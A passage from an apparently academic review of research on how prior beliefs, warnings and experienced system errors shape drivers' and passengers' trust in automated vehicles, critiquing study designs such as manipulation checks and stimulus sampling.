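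The cause of this is less clear than it appears from the numbers, because the introductions consisted of more than information. FAAC's *Driver Research*, a training firm's summary of the experiment, describes the three parts. Both groups watched the same video on how automated driving works, but the trust-lowered group saw an extra scene in which the driver calmly takes over. Both then read a description of the system, which presented a take-over as possible at any time to the trust-lowered group and as possible but unlikely to the trust-promoted group. Finally, everyone took a practice drive of about two minutes that ended with a request to take over. The road was empty for the trust-promoted group, while the trust-lowered group had to take over at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle.

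Those drivers had therefore rehearsed an emergency much like the one that followed. They may have reacted sooner because they trusted the car less, because they expected to be needed, or because they had just practised the manoeuvre. Only the video and the text changed beliefs through information alone, while the practice drive gave drivers experience. An unknown part of the effect that people attribute to prior information when they cite the study therefore came from the two-minute practice drive. A third group with the cautious text and the easy practice drive would have separated the effect of information from that of experience.

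The abstract of Körber and colleagues' paper says the trust-promoted group had 3.65 times the odds of overruling the automation in the first optional situation and five times the odds in the last. This doesn't fit the other findings, because people who trust a system more, and watch the road less, should overrule it less often. According to FAAC, the trust-lowered drivers took control more often, so the abstract probably has the groups reversed. In either case, the gap was no smaller in the last situation than in the first, even though the emergency came between them. But the groups experienced that emergency differently, with six people in one group crashing, so we can't tell from the last situation how much of the original belief remained.

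The experiment also had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether one introduction made drivers complacent or the other made them careful. Körber and colleagues provide good evidence that what happens before a drive can change reliance during it, perhaps with serious consequences. But the car performed the same in both groups, so they provide no evidence that this matters more than how well the car drives. Avetisyan and colleagues could not have detected such an effect because their participants watched a recording and could not take control.

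### How long a false description lasts

Beggiato and Krems followed people for longer in a study of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. They selected 51 of 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, including the situations it cannot handle. Another read an idealised description that omitted these problems. The third read a wrong description that warned of additional problems, which never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same system.

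Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers who had read the false warnings began with less trust than the correctly informed group, but their trust grew in the same steady way over the drives. Problems they never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system, so it came to resemble that of the correctly informed drivers, and the exaggerated warnings did no lasting damage.

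The idealised description had a longer-lasting effect. Trust fell steadily among drivers who had read it beforehand and did not recover within the three drives. Trust in the correctly informed group rose throughout, although both groups met the same failures.

The description drivers were given determined whether a failure counted as bad news, so it makes little sense to ask whether belief or experience was stronger here. For example, a correctly informed driver who sees the cruise control stop detecting the car ahead on a bend learns that the description was accurate, while a driver given the idealised description learns that the system is worse than promised. This second driver may also resent the omission, which would lower her trust in the manufacturer as well as the car.

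Avetisyan and colleagues found no such interaction between information and errors. One likely reason is that their texts gave accident rates for vehicles in general. Reading that self-driving cars crash 9.1 times per million miles gives people no particular reason to expect one to get stuck at roadworks, so the warning could not make that failure less surprising. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from their result about specific, accurate warnings. The comparison is loose, however, because cruise control automates far less than a driverless taxi, and Beggiato and Krems had only 17 people in each group.

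Drivers can become less alert to a problem they were warned about but never encounter, and trust ratings don't capture this change. During each drive, participants worked on a visual task beside the steering wheel whenever they felt able to. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had encountered the problem once. Those who had read about non-existent problems were already less alert to them on the second drive. This was harmless because the problems were imaginary, but a true warning about a rare fault could fade in the same way, which would make drivers' trust less well calibrated. In a companion study on real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual before using the system, and the limitations they never encountered also faded from their understanding of it.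 Beggiato recommends that cars remind drivers of such limitations from time to time.

### What a manipulation check must show

A manipulation check has to show that a warning changed what people believe about the danger. Asking them to repeat what they read is not enough, because a participant can remember the warning's figure of 9.1 without believing it. It would be better to ask participants how likely they think a ten-mile trip in an automated taxi is to end in a crash. Their answers should differ between groups in the intended direction and by enough to matter.

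Avetisyan and colleagues checked initial trust rather than perceived risk. Trust could have changed because the texts altered people's estimate of the danger, but also because the reassuring text made the technology sound impressive or the alarming video put viewers in a bad mood. Participants who answer ten questions about trust straight after a frightening video can also guess what the experimenter expects. One remedy is to test the materials beforehand on people who never see the rides. This also avoids asking participants for an opinion before the rides, since those who have just written down a low one may stick to it later to appear consistent.

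Researchers should ask about the risk of automated vehicles in general both before and after the ride. Avetisyan and colleagues asked afterwards about reliability, accident risk, uncertainty and safety, but these questions, like those about trust, covered only the drive that participants had just seen. A participant could have rated that drive as safe while still thinking automated vehicles were dangerous.

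The manipulation check should also establish that the treatment changed nothing else important. Körber and colleagues confirmed that their introductions affected trust, but a trust questionnaire can't detect that one group had also practised an emergency. Beggiato and Krems had the most suitable measure of these studies, a questionnaire on what drivers thought the system could and could not do. This let them track a false belief as it weakened over several drives, instead of inferring the change from trust.

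### Beliefs held for minutes and beliefs held for years

Even a perfect manipulation check measures only what someone believes, and how firmly she believes it also determines what a ride can do. A simple model makes the difference visible. Suppose a student who has just read a leaflet and a lorry driver who has followed the subject for ten years both expect an automated vehicle to handle half of all difficult situations. The student's opinion carries as much weight as two observations, one success and one failure. The lorry driver's carries as much weight as 40, split evenly. Under a standard rule for updating such beliefs, each adds what they see to what they already have:

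expected success rate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (all prior and observed cases)

Both now watch the vehicle handle ten difficult situations correctly. The student's expectation rises to 11/12, or 92%, and the lorry driver's to 30/50, or 60%, even though they would have scored the same on a questionnaire before the ride. If an experiment creates a belief like the student's and finds that a ride overturns it, that doesn't show that a ride would overturn a belief like the lorry driver's.

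Long-held beliefs may also be more persistent for reasons the model leaves out. A person who has distrusted automated cars for years has probably repeated the opinion to friends, remembers several crashes, and is practised at explaining away good performance. But a belief isn't strong just because it is old. Many people have never given automated vehicles much thought, and a vivid video seen five minutes ago may influence them more than a vague unease they have had since 2018. The information in the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues was as fresh as possible and still had little visible effect on ride ratings, which counts in favour of their conclusion.

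Researchers cannot randomly assign long-held beliefs, so they can only measure them. In *Scared to Trust*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) measured how anxious people felt just before using an automated driving system for the first time. Participants who were more anxious beforehand still trusted the system less after a simulator drive. Those with higher self-esteem and more confidence in their own abilities trusted it more, partly because they felt less anxious. The anxiety may not have reflected a belief about danger, since a generally nervous person might report anxiety before the drive and distrust after it whatever she thinks about crash rates. Kraus and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which mood influenced trust most at the beginning and less with repeated use.

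Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, found that initial trust did not significantly predict how participants' gaze, hazard detection or braking speed changed between fully automated and semi-automated driving. The participants were 30 young men with a mean age of about 20 and no experience of driver assistance. They completed a 12-item trust questionnaire, then 20 trials each of fully automated, manual and semi-automated driving on a desktop simulator.

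That result is weak evidence that initial trust makes no difference. With 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so the experiment would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. Tang and colleagues also used a difference as their outcome, subtracting each man's score under full automation from his score under semi-automation. A man whose high trust led him to neglect the instruments equally in both conditions would have a difference of zero, the same as a cautious man who checked them constantly. In addition, the conditions came in the same order for everyone and used different displays, and nobody rated their trust again after driving.

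Tang and colleagues did find one odd pattern. Men who were more trusting of other people reported less initial trust in automation, yet semi-automation slowed their braking, relative to manual driving, more than it slowed that of less trusting men. The researchers suggest that these men said they distrusted the machine but relied on it in practice, as some people do with a teammate. The analysis was exploratory, and with this many comparisons one or two would reach significance by chance. If the pattern is real, researchers who measure initial trust with a questionnaire can misjudge who will rely on a system too much.

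A stronger design would survey people's beliefs months in advance, as part of an unrelated study, and later randomly assign the same people to a good or a bad ride. Their beliefs would still not be randomly assigned, so temperament could still explain any overall difference in trust between sceptics and enthusiasts. But the researchers could see whether the same bad ride reduces sceptics' trust less than enthusiasts', and whether a good ride narrows the gap in trust between the two groups.

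## What system errors do to trust, and for how long

Researchers who give participants experience of an automated vehicle have to decide how it will drive and, usually, what errors it will make. A simulated car can swerve out of its lane, brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, or beep and hand back control without explanation. Researchers can also vary how severe the error is, how often and when in the drive it happens, and whether the participant can see it and understand its cause.

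These choices affect the result of the comparison with prior beliefs. A team that shows participants a collision will probably find a larger effect of experience than a team that shows a broken turn signal, even if both gave the same warning beforehand.

### Misses, false alarms and hidden faults

A system that looks for hazards can miss a real one or give a false alarm by reacting to one that doesn't exist. *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) compared these errors with 80 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants did a visual search task while the car drove, and each drive included 12 events at which the system could make an error. Depending on the group, it made no errors, four false alarms, four misses, or two of each.

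People who experienced misses trusted the system less afterwards than people who experienced false alarms (t(39) = 3.82, p < .001). But anyone who failed to take over in time after a miss set off the emergency brakes and lost points, so the result may reflect the consequences of the errors as much as their type. On a busy road, where braking for nothing can cause a rear-end collision, false alarms might damage trust more.

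A person also has to notice an error before it can change her trust. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022), a simulator study of 38 people, compared an obvious failure, a ransomware attack, with a silent one, in which the turn signals stopped working. Trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware. The two differ in more than visibility, since a criminal attack is more alarming than a missing signal. Still, a driver who never looks at the indicators has no reason to trust the car less and will trust it too much, because changing lanes without signalling is dangerous.

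Frequent small disagreements with the car may do little harm to trust. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, drivers overruled the car's lane centring 3.1 times a minute, yet conflicts with the automation did not affect their trust in it. This is some evidence against the warning by Avetisyan and colleagues that even minor errors significantly erode trust, although Level 2 drivers, unlike taxi passengers, expect to correct the car.

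### Separating a bad car from a bad road

Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust over three simulated drives of about 15 minutes each, all on the same 33 km stretch of motorway. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving, and the team told them nothing about the system's limits. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. The experimenters asked them over an intercom, eight times in each drive, to rate how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

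Mean trust fell from 5.72 on the first drive, which was sunny and smooth, to 3.77 on the second, which the researchers call high-risk. On the second drive, drivers also took over manually more often (3.3 times on average, up from 1.3) and looked at the tablet less (27% of the time, down from 42%).

The second drive combined heavy rain, slight swerves and a threat to participants' pay, so we can't tell how much of the almost two-point drop came from the danger of the situation and how much came from the car's poorer driving.

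The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the order can't explain the drop, because trust usually grows with use and should have been higher on the second drive. But they had told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, so trust gained on the first drive may not have carried over. This weakens their argument, though the drop is so large that the order is still an unlikely explanation.

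Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a cleaner design in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships*. They had 37 licensed drivers use a simulated car under every combination of high or low reliability and good or poor visibility, which separated the effects of the car from those of the surroundings. Low reliability reduced trust, while low visibility had no significant effect. If the same was true of Ebinger and colleagues' drivers, the swerves or the threat to their pay lowered trust more than the rain did. But poor visibility in a simulator endangers nobody, and a non-significant result from 37 people doesn't rule out a modest effect.

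Drivers who trusted the system more tended to watch the road less, but this link was weaker when visibility was poor. A driver may therefore trust the car as much in fog as in sunshine but still watch the road more closely in fog.

In Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' 2020 experiment, drivers felt more at risk on curvy roads than on straight ones, and those who felt more at risk trusted the system less. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for visibility. An error can make a driver both feel at risk and distrust the car, so the correlation doesn't show that the curves themselves lowered trust. Participants in *No Risk No Trust* likewise judged risk partly by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. When researchers use swerves to make a drive riskier, the effect they attribute to risk is at least partly due to the car's performance.

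### Reliability rates and how researchers describe them

Most experiments compare a good drive with a bad one, but Li's 2025 experiment on reliability and framing used three levels of performance. Thirty people, nearly all students, each took 16 short trips through simulated fog. As the car approached a junction, a screen reported whether the system had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight. The participant then had seven seconds to choose. The system's advice was correct 100% of the time for one group of ten, 75% for another and 50% for the last.

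Mean trust on the five-point STS-AD was 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 respectively. The first fall in reliability lowered trust by 0.65 points and the second by 0.31. With two options, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing, yet participants still rated their trust at about the middle of the scale. They could see the junction and completed 98% of the trips successfully, so bad advice did them little harm. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like poor resolution at the lower end, where a large loss of capability produced only a small loss of trust.

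However, the effect of reliability combines experience with prior information, and the experiment can't separate the two. Before every trip, participants read a sentence describing the system. The group with perfect advice read that it had "an absolutely high chance of driving task success", while the 50% group, which had the worst system, read that it had "a low chance". Li also told participants before each trip that they were about to use a different supplier's system. Anyone who believed this had only the description and one trip to judge each system by.

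The experiment separately compared two framings of that sentence, which mentioned the chance of success half the time and the chance of failure the other half. The framing made no significant difference to trust (p = .092), and average trust was slightly higher with the negative wording (3.56) than with the positive wording (3.47). Some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed any difference, and one said they had become numb to the sentences by the last few trips.

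A high chance of success and a low chance of failure describe the same danger, so the wording gave people no reason to believe that one system was riskier than another. The result therefore isn't evidence that prior risk beliefs don't matter. Testing those beliefs would have required telling people with the same system different things about its reliability.

The analysis also treats the 480 ratings as if they came from 480 people. This makes the comparison between reliability groups look more certain than it is, since each group had only ten members. The same mistake makes any small difference between the framings harder to detect, because each person read both versions and the analysis didn't compare each person's own ratings.

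Li also reports more trust in "false alarm" events (3.57) than in "miss" events (3.46), but this does not clearly support Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' finding that misses damage trust more. The labels describe the scene at the junction, whether or not the system made an error there, so the group with perfect advice rated both kinds of event without ever experiencing a miss or a false alarm. The 0.11-point difference may only show that people are more cautious when a pedestrian is about to cross. Its significance is also unclear, because the F value printed for it is the same as the one for framing.

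### How quickly trust recovers

In the third drive, Ebinger and colleagues twice made the car swerve strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced this in the first ten kilometres and the other half in the last twelve. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. The difference was not significant (p = .629), but with 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anywhere from about 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than an early one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether timing matters.

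In the early group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully during the drive. Drivers' attention to the road rose with the failure and fell again when the car drove normally. The late group had about six kilometres left after its second failure, roughly three minutes at the speed limit, so there was much less time to observe their trust afterward.

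This difference in remaining time may explain why two older experiments outside driving, described by Ebinger and colleagues, disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more. The experiment that found late failures more harmful measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still recent. The one that found early failures more harmful added up changes in trust throughout the session, so an early failure left more time for low ratings to enter the total. The same temporary loss of trust could have produced both results.

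It also matters for the comparison between experience and belief. If Avetisyan and colleagues had shown participants ten more minutes of smooth driving before the questionnaire, they might have found a much smaller effect of experience, but the effect of a warning might also have shrunk.

Trust recovered more slowly in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, a master's thesis by Mishler (2019). In the study, 122 students supervised a simulated Level 2 car on seven separate drives and rated their trust after each. Most drives lasted five or six minutes. On the fourth, which was shorter, roadworks blocked the lane. For one group, the car steered around them. For another, it gave a take-over request of three beeps about six seconds before impact. For the third, it drove towards the roadworks without reacting, and the driver had to notice the problem.

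Trust rose over the first three drives, then fell in both groups that had to intervene. Of the 42 drivers who heard beeps telling them to take over, 41 avoided a crash, compared with 16 of the 42 who had no warning. Trust after the drive did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .229), but Mishler's follow-up test could not establish that the losses were equal, and average trust was somewhat lower after the failure without a warning. Trust may have fallen among the warned drivers because the car gave them no reason for the beeps and little time to act.

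The error at the roadworks cancelled the trust that people had gained from three good drives. Over the next three error-free drives, which lasted a quarter of an hour in total, trust in both groups rose slowly, then levelled off. It returned to about its level before the first drive, but not to its level just before the roadworks.

The wording of the questions may partly explain why this result differs from Ebinger and colleagues'. Ebinger and colleagues asked how much drivers trusted the system "at the moment", and a driver whose car is holding its lane again can reasonably give a high answer. Mishler told participants to rate the system as a whole across all the drives, so the roadworks should still have affected their ratings. Severity is a less convincing explanation, because trust did not fully recover even among drivers who had heard the beeps and avoided a crash.

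Mishler also had half the participants drive at night, expecting that they would find this harder and make allowances for the car's errors. Lighting made no difference to trust, but it also made no significant difference to how difficult people found the drives. The manipulation had therefore failed, and the experiment provides little evidence about how situational danger affects trust. The car's performance did affect the difficulty ratings. People whose car had ignored the roadworks rated the later drives as harder than did people whose car had made no errors, although the drives were identical.

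Psychologists at Ulm University, who distinguish a system's limitations from its malfunctions, measured recovery over shorter intervals. In the first of two experiments, 31 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway through the drive. It signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. This group's trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, they trusted the car as much as those who had seen no malfunction.

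Trust also fell after a first take-over request and then recovered. It fell again after a second request near the end of the session and had not recovered by the final rating. The researchers suggest that repeated requests may do more lasting damage, but participants also had little automated driving left in which to rebuild trust. The malfunction was mild because the car handled it safely by itself. If the car had hit the barrier, drivers would probably have needed more than one good overtaking manoeuvre to regain their trust.

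### Errors that people expect

If a passenger has read that automated taxis struggle with roadworks and her taxi then stops in the middle of them, she might lose less trust than other passengers would, because she learns nothing new from the error. Or she might lose more, because she now has proof of something she had only feared.

Both reactions are reasonable, and which is more likely may depend on what the warning said. If she read that this model misreads temporary signs and then pulls over safely, she can treat the stop as a known exception. If she read that automated vehicles are dangerous, she may see the stop as further evidence of the danger and wonder what else the taxi will get wrong. Someone who has heard a warning may also start with less trust to lose, so a smaller drop in trust doesn't by itself show that she was less surprised.

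The second Ulm experiment tested the effect of a specific warning. Its 47 participants used nearly the same simulator, and for some of them the car again malfunctioned midway through the drive. One group learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could disrupt the sensors and make the car stop. This group also heard in detail how the car would stop and saw it do so in a practice drive. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

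Among people given little information, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction and returned to 5.55 after the next manoeuvre. Among those given the detailed warning, trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The warning had not significantly lowered trust before the drive, so the smaller fall can't be due to a lower starting level. People given the warning also found the malfunction less unexpected.

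This supports the idea that a warning softens the effect of an error, but the evidence is weak. The two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers found a significant dip and recovery in one group and none in the other, but did not test whether the groups differed. With so few people, the 0.4-point difference between the two groups' falls in trust could easily be chance.

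The practice drive also complicates the result because, as in Körber and colleagues' experiment, one group had rehearsed the event as well as read about it. In the first Ulm experiment, all participants had seen a malfunction in practice without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points when another occurred. Familiarity alone apparently did not protect trust, so the explanation probably helped. Comparing two small experiments in this way is only suggestive, but Beggiato and Krems similarly found that, over a longer period, drivers with an accurate description of cruise control kept gaining trust despite its failures.

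General warnings about danger seem to have little effect on how much errors lower trust. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, errors lowered trust by almost the same amount whatever people had read beforehand. The alarming statistics could have made some people less surprised by the errors and confirmed the fears of others, so that the two reactions cancelled out in the average. The experiment had too few people in each group to check for this.

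A larger study looked at expectations people already had. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2020), in *Expectations and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, surveyed 443 American drivers, chosen to resemble the country's driving population, with an average age of 47. Participants rated what they expected of automated vehicles, then watched four videos in which a car drove normally or aggressively in sun or snow. After each video they rated how well the vehicle performed and how much they trusted it. Zhang and colleagues fitted this equation, where E is expectation and P is perceived performance:

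trust = 4.060 − 0.069E + 0.451P − 0.032E² + 0.026EP + 0.018P²

The coefficients make sense if E and P measure distance from the centre of each scale, as is usual with this method. The table shows the trust the equation then predicts for people one point above or below the centre.

| | Performance seemed poor | Performance seemed good |
|---|---|---|
| Expected little | 3.69 | 4.54 |
| Expected a lot | 3.50 | 4.45 |

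Trust is highest when a car does better than expected and lowest when it does worse, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted. But the car's performance changes trust by almost a full point, while prior expectations change it by less than 0.2. The gap in trust between good and poor performance is slightly smaller for people who expected little (0.85 points, against 0.95). This fits the view that poor performance damages trust less when people expect it, though a tenth of a point would make little practical difference.

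These numbers may understate the importance of expectations. People who expect a bad drive may see the same manoeuvre as worse than others do, which would lower P and therefore trust. An equation that compares people with equal P leaves out this influence, just as Avetisyan and colleagues' adjustment for initial trust left out part of the effect of their risk information. Zhang and colleagues also measured expectations rather than changing them, so people with low expectations may have differed in other ways, such as temperament.

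They interpret one of their results too literally. They write that trust is highest when perceived performance is 4.091 times expectation, but 4.091 is the slope of a line that describes the shape of the fitted surface, not a ratio that a manufacturer could aim for. In the equation, better perceived performance raises trust at every level of expectation on the scale.

Errors in a car's explanations can also lower trust, even when the car drives perfectly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short simulated rides in which the car explained its actions by voice and on a dashboard display. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. One explanation was accurate, for example that the car was braking for a pedestrian. Another gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist. The third gave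 both the wrong reason and the wrong action, for example that the car was merging right when it was actually slowing down.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the vehicle | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the car's driving fell by more than two points although its driving had not changed. It fell further when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused an accident. Participants may have reasoned that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has faulty sensors and will sooner or later drive badly. That would be a sensible inference, and it means people can treat an error as evidence about dangers they haven't seen. Participants also saw the accurate and inaccurate versions of the same ride in one session, which made the mistakes easier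 to notice than they would be for a passenger glancing up from her phone.

People who trusted automated vehicles more at the start gave higher ratings throughout. Initial trust correlated at .52 with comfort and .51 with confidence in the car's driving, so prior attitudes mattered alongside the errors. But Kaufman and colleagues do not report whether a wrong explanation lowered distrustful people's ratings more or less than trusting people's, which is where the two predictions differ.

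Participants reported their general trust in automated vehicles before and after the session. Two thirds of the rides contained a wrong explanation, yet general trust did not change significantly. The only change was that participants felt less able to understand why such vehicles make their decisions. If the errors had confirmed a widespread fear of the technology, general trust should have fallen. However, the cars in the videos never drove badly. A passenger whose taxi announced a wrong turn and then took it might have lost trust in automated vehicles generally.

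## Limits of videos and simulators as experience

In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, participants sat at a desk and watched a stranger's two rides on a 27-inch screen. None of them rode in an automated vehicle themselves. The researchers call this direct experience, and how broadly their conclusion applies depends partly on whether watching a recorded ride counts as that.

### What a viewer lacks

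A vehicle on a screen can't injure the person watching it. When the taxi in the recording stops across the road, no other car can hit the viewer, and she can guess that a university wouldn't show her a ride that ended in a death. She doesn't feel the abrupt turn before the stop, she can't brake or ask the taxi to pull over, and nobody will blame her for what happens.

How much these limits matter depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver who overlooks an error may cause a crash and be held responsible for it, so a recording leaves out most of what supervising involves. A passenger in an automated taxi has little control over the driving and no responsibility for it, so a recording mainly leaves out the danger and the motion.

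Researchers at Stanford University argued in 2016 that people may act differently when the danger seems to be their own, and they built a simulator test around this idea. Their 42 participants first met five situations, such as a closed lane and a road without markings, that taught them what the automation could handle. Then another car cut in close ahead. A collision was impossible, but 30 of the 42 took evasive action. Asked afterwards what they had thought the car would do, 17 said they had expected it to cope, yet 15 of those 17 had intervened. (The researchers' text has 13 of the 21 drivers of the more capable car holding back. Their table has 13 intervening, and only the table fits the total of 30.)

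Someone watching a recording of the same scene could have reported an expectation but could not have grabbed the wheel. The experiment had no such comparison group, so it doesn't show how much first-person danger changes trust. Grabbing the wheel may also be a reflex. A simulator only imitates danger, even when researchers put participants' pay at stake, as Ebinger and colleagues did.

Watching a recording may weaken the influence of both experience and prior beliefs on trust. Errors might matter more in a real taxi, but real danger could make prior beliefs matter more too, since a rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles has some bearing on the safety of someone about to get in and none on that of someone at a desk. We can't tell from the recording alone which influence it weakens more, so we can't conclude that Avetisyan and colleagues underestimated the effect of experience.

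### Watching as experience and as information

One reason to count a recording as information rather than experience is that somebody chose it. Suppose one fleet gets stuck at roadworks on one ride in ten and another on one ride in a thousand. A passenger who gets stuck on her first ride has evidence favouring the worse fleet by 100 to 1. If an experimenter searched for a bad ride to show a viewer, the viewer learns almost nothing about which fleet it came from, because either fleet would eventually produce one. She learns only that the failure can happen, which she could also have learned from a news report.

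Both treatments in the 2025 experiment also included video, so they were more alike than the words "belief" and "experience" suggest. If watching video is a way of receiving information, the experiment compared general footage with specific, vivid footage, and it is unsurprising that the specific footage had more influence on ratings of the rides it showed.

However, viewers see for themselves how the vehicle drives. *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial on closed university roads in Bristol. In it, 35 people who mainly drive sat in the front of an automated Land Rover, while 60 who mainly cycle or walk watched the same manoeuvres from the footway. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of seven events. Averaged over the events, trust was 8.2 among the drivers, 8.2 among the pedestrians and 8.0 among the cyclists,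 and the groups did not differ significantly on any event.

For a car that drives well, watching may be nearly as good as riding. But the riders and watchers were different kinds of people, and the watchers saw a real, full-size car from the footway, not a video. The car also gave way whenever it should have. If it had lurched towards the kerb, the riders and watchers might have disagreed.

Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) compared watching with doing in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*. They divided 84 people into four groups before a simulated Level 3 drive. One group spent an hour with texts and videos about the system, including how to take over. Two groups covered the same content in a virtual reality headset and practised taking over, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. The fourth group had no introduction.

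At the first critical take-over request, people without an introduction took 4.63 seconds to respond, those who had watched the videos took 3.72, and those who had practised with a controller or a wheel took 2.94 and 2.83. After the first block of driving, only the two practice groups trusted the automation significantly more than the group without an introduction, but their trust did not differ significantly from the video group's. The practice groups also scored higher on a knowledge test (63% and 66%, against 46% for the video group), so practice may have raised trust by teaching people more about the system.

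By the end of the third block, trust had risen from 3.73 to 5.18 in the group without an introduction and from 4.13 to 5.39 in the video group, and the four groups no longer differed significantly. Here an hour of video was the prior information and driving was the experience, and the driving seems to have made up for whatever the video left out. This is better evidence that the effect of prior information fades with use than a comparison of two recordings can provide. But the introductions were meant to teach people how to use the system, not to frighten them, so the result may not hold for risk beliefs.

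### One recording for each condition

Avetisyan and colleagues represented bad driving with one recording and good driving with another. Judging by the number of ten-second segments in the heart rate data, the first lasts about 14 minutes and the second about 12.5. Besides getting stuck at the roadworks, the taxi in the first recording waits during a support call, repeatedly moves off and stops, and displays incorrect trip information. In the second, it drives along side streets and a busy main road, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights.

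The researchers mention no roadworks in the second ride, so the taxi that drove flawlessly may have had an easier route. Viewers who trusted it more could have been responding to its competence, to the easier route, or to the absence of a long, boring wait.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on designing behavioural experiments, lists two pitfalls that apply here. One is changing several features at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them had the effect. The other is getting a result that depends on the particular materials rather than the category they represent. Filming both rides on the same route would solve the first problem but not the second, since that route might be unusual.

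In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl argued that an experiment with one example per category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. They describe studies of how credible jurors find child witnesses, some of which found children less credible than adults, some more credible and some equally credible. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script, so the results could reflect those two individuals rather than their ages. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them.

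Wells and Windschitl suggest naming the example instead of the category, which makes it easier to notice when a claim generalises from too few examples. "Errors lower trust by 1.84 points" then becomes "people trusted the taxi in the roadworks recording 1.84 points less than the taxi in the other recording". The original sentence generalises from two videos, although the result is certain only for these participants and recordings. Claims about the risk information have the same problem, because each group received only one text and one video.

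A calculation with an invented figure shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers collected many recordings of rides with errors and many without, and average trust varied from one recording to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each kind. If they drew one recording of each kind at random, chance in the choice of recordings alone would give the difference between them a standard deviation of

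√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points

and this figure would be the same with 70 viewers or 7,000. Avetisyan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.61 to 2.09 for the effect of performance, which allows only for chance in the choice of viewers. Allowing for the choice of recordings as well would widen it to about 0.4 to 3.3. Errors would still lower trust, but the effect could be a quarter of the published size. The real variation between recordings might be smaller or larger than 0.5, and with one recording of each kind there is no way to estimate it.

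### Several recordings and matched scenes

Researchers can reduce this problem by showing several rides of each kind. With eight recordings per condition, the 0.71 in the example falls to 0.25. It also helps to show each scene in two versions, one where the vehicle fails and one where it drives safely, on the same road and in the same traffic.

Ayoub and colleagues came close to this design. They found 30 situations in web videos and recreated them in a game engine, with a failed and a successful version of each. In one, a lorry has broken down at the roadside, and the car either changes lanes in time or drives into it. The clips lasted 26 seconds on average. In each of three sessions, 42 students rated their trust after 20 clips in random order. One, four or six of the clips showed a failure, depending on the session. The more failures a session contained, the less the students trusted the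 vehicle, a result that no single strange scene could have produced.

The one flaw in the matching was the weather. The team set the failures in fog, snow or other bad weather but used such weather in only three of the successful clips, so students could have rated the car lower because of the weather rather than its failures. The team also analysed the ratings without treating the scenes as a random factor.

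Treating scenes as a random factor in a statistical model means treating them, like participants, as a sample from a larger set. This widens the margin of error if the effect varies from scene to scene. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), researchers can claim that other scenes would give similar results only if they use this kind of model.

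Simonsohn (2025) thinks in *Stimulus Plots* that researchers have worried too much about this kind of generalisation and too little about whether their materials work for the reason they suppose. He thinks five to ten well-chosen examples are often enough, provided researchers show the result for each one. In a study he reanalysed, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Participants found this more acceptable on average when the person whose secret it was had acted intentionally, but nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where participants may have wanted to get help for the person.

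The two recommendations are compatible, and Simonsohn's is especially useful for research on driving. If trust fell sharply after a taxi blocked the road but hardly at all after it missed a turn, an average over both would hide that difference, which is what an engineer most needs to know.

Repeating the 2025 experiment with the same two recordings and ten times as many people would only measure the difference between those two recordings more precisely. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new materials in a replication, and often more of them.

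### What participants could guess

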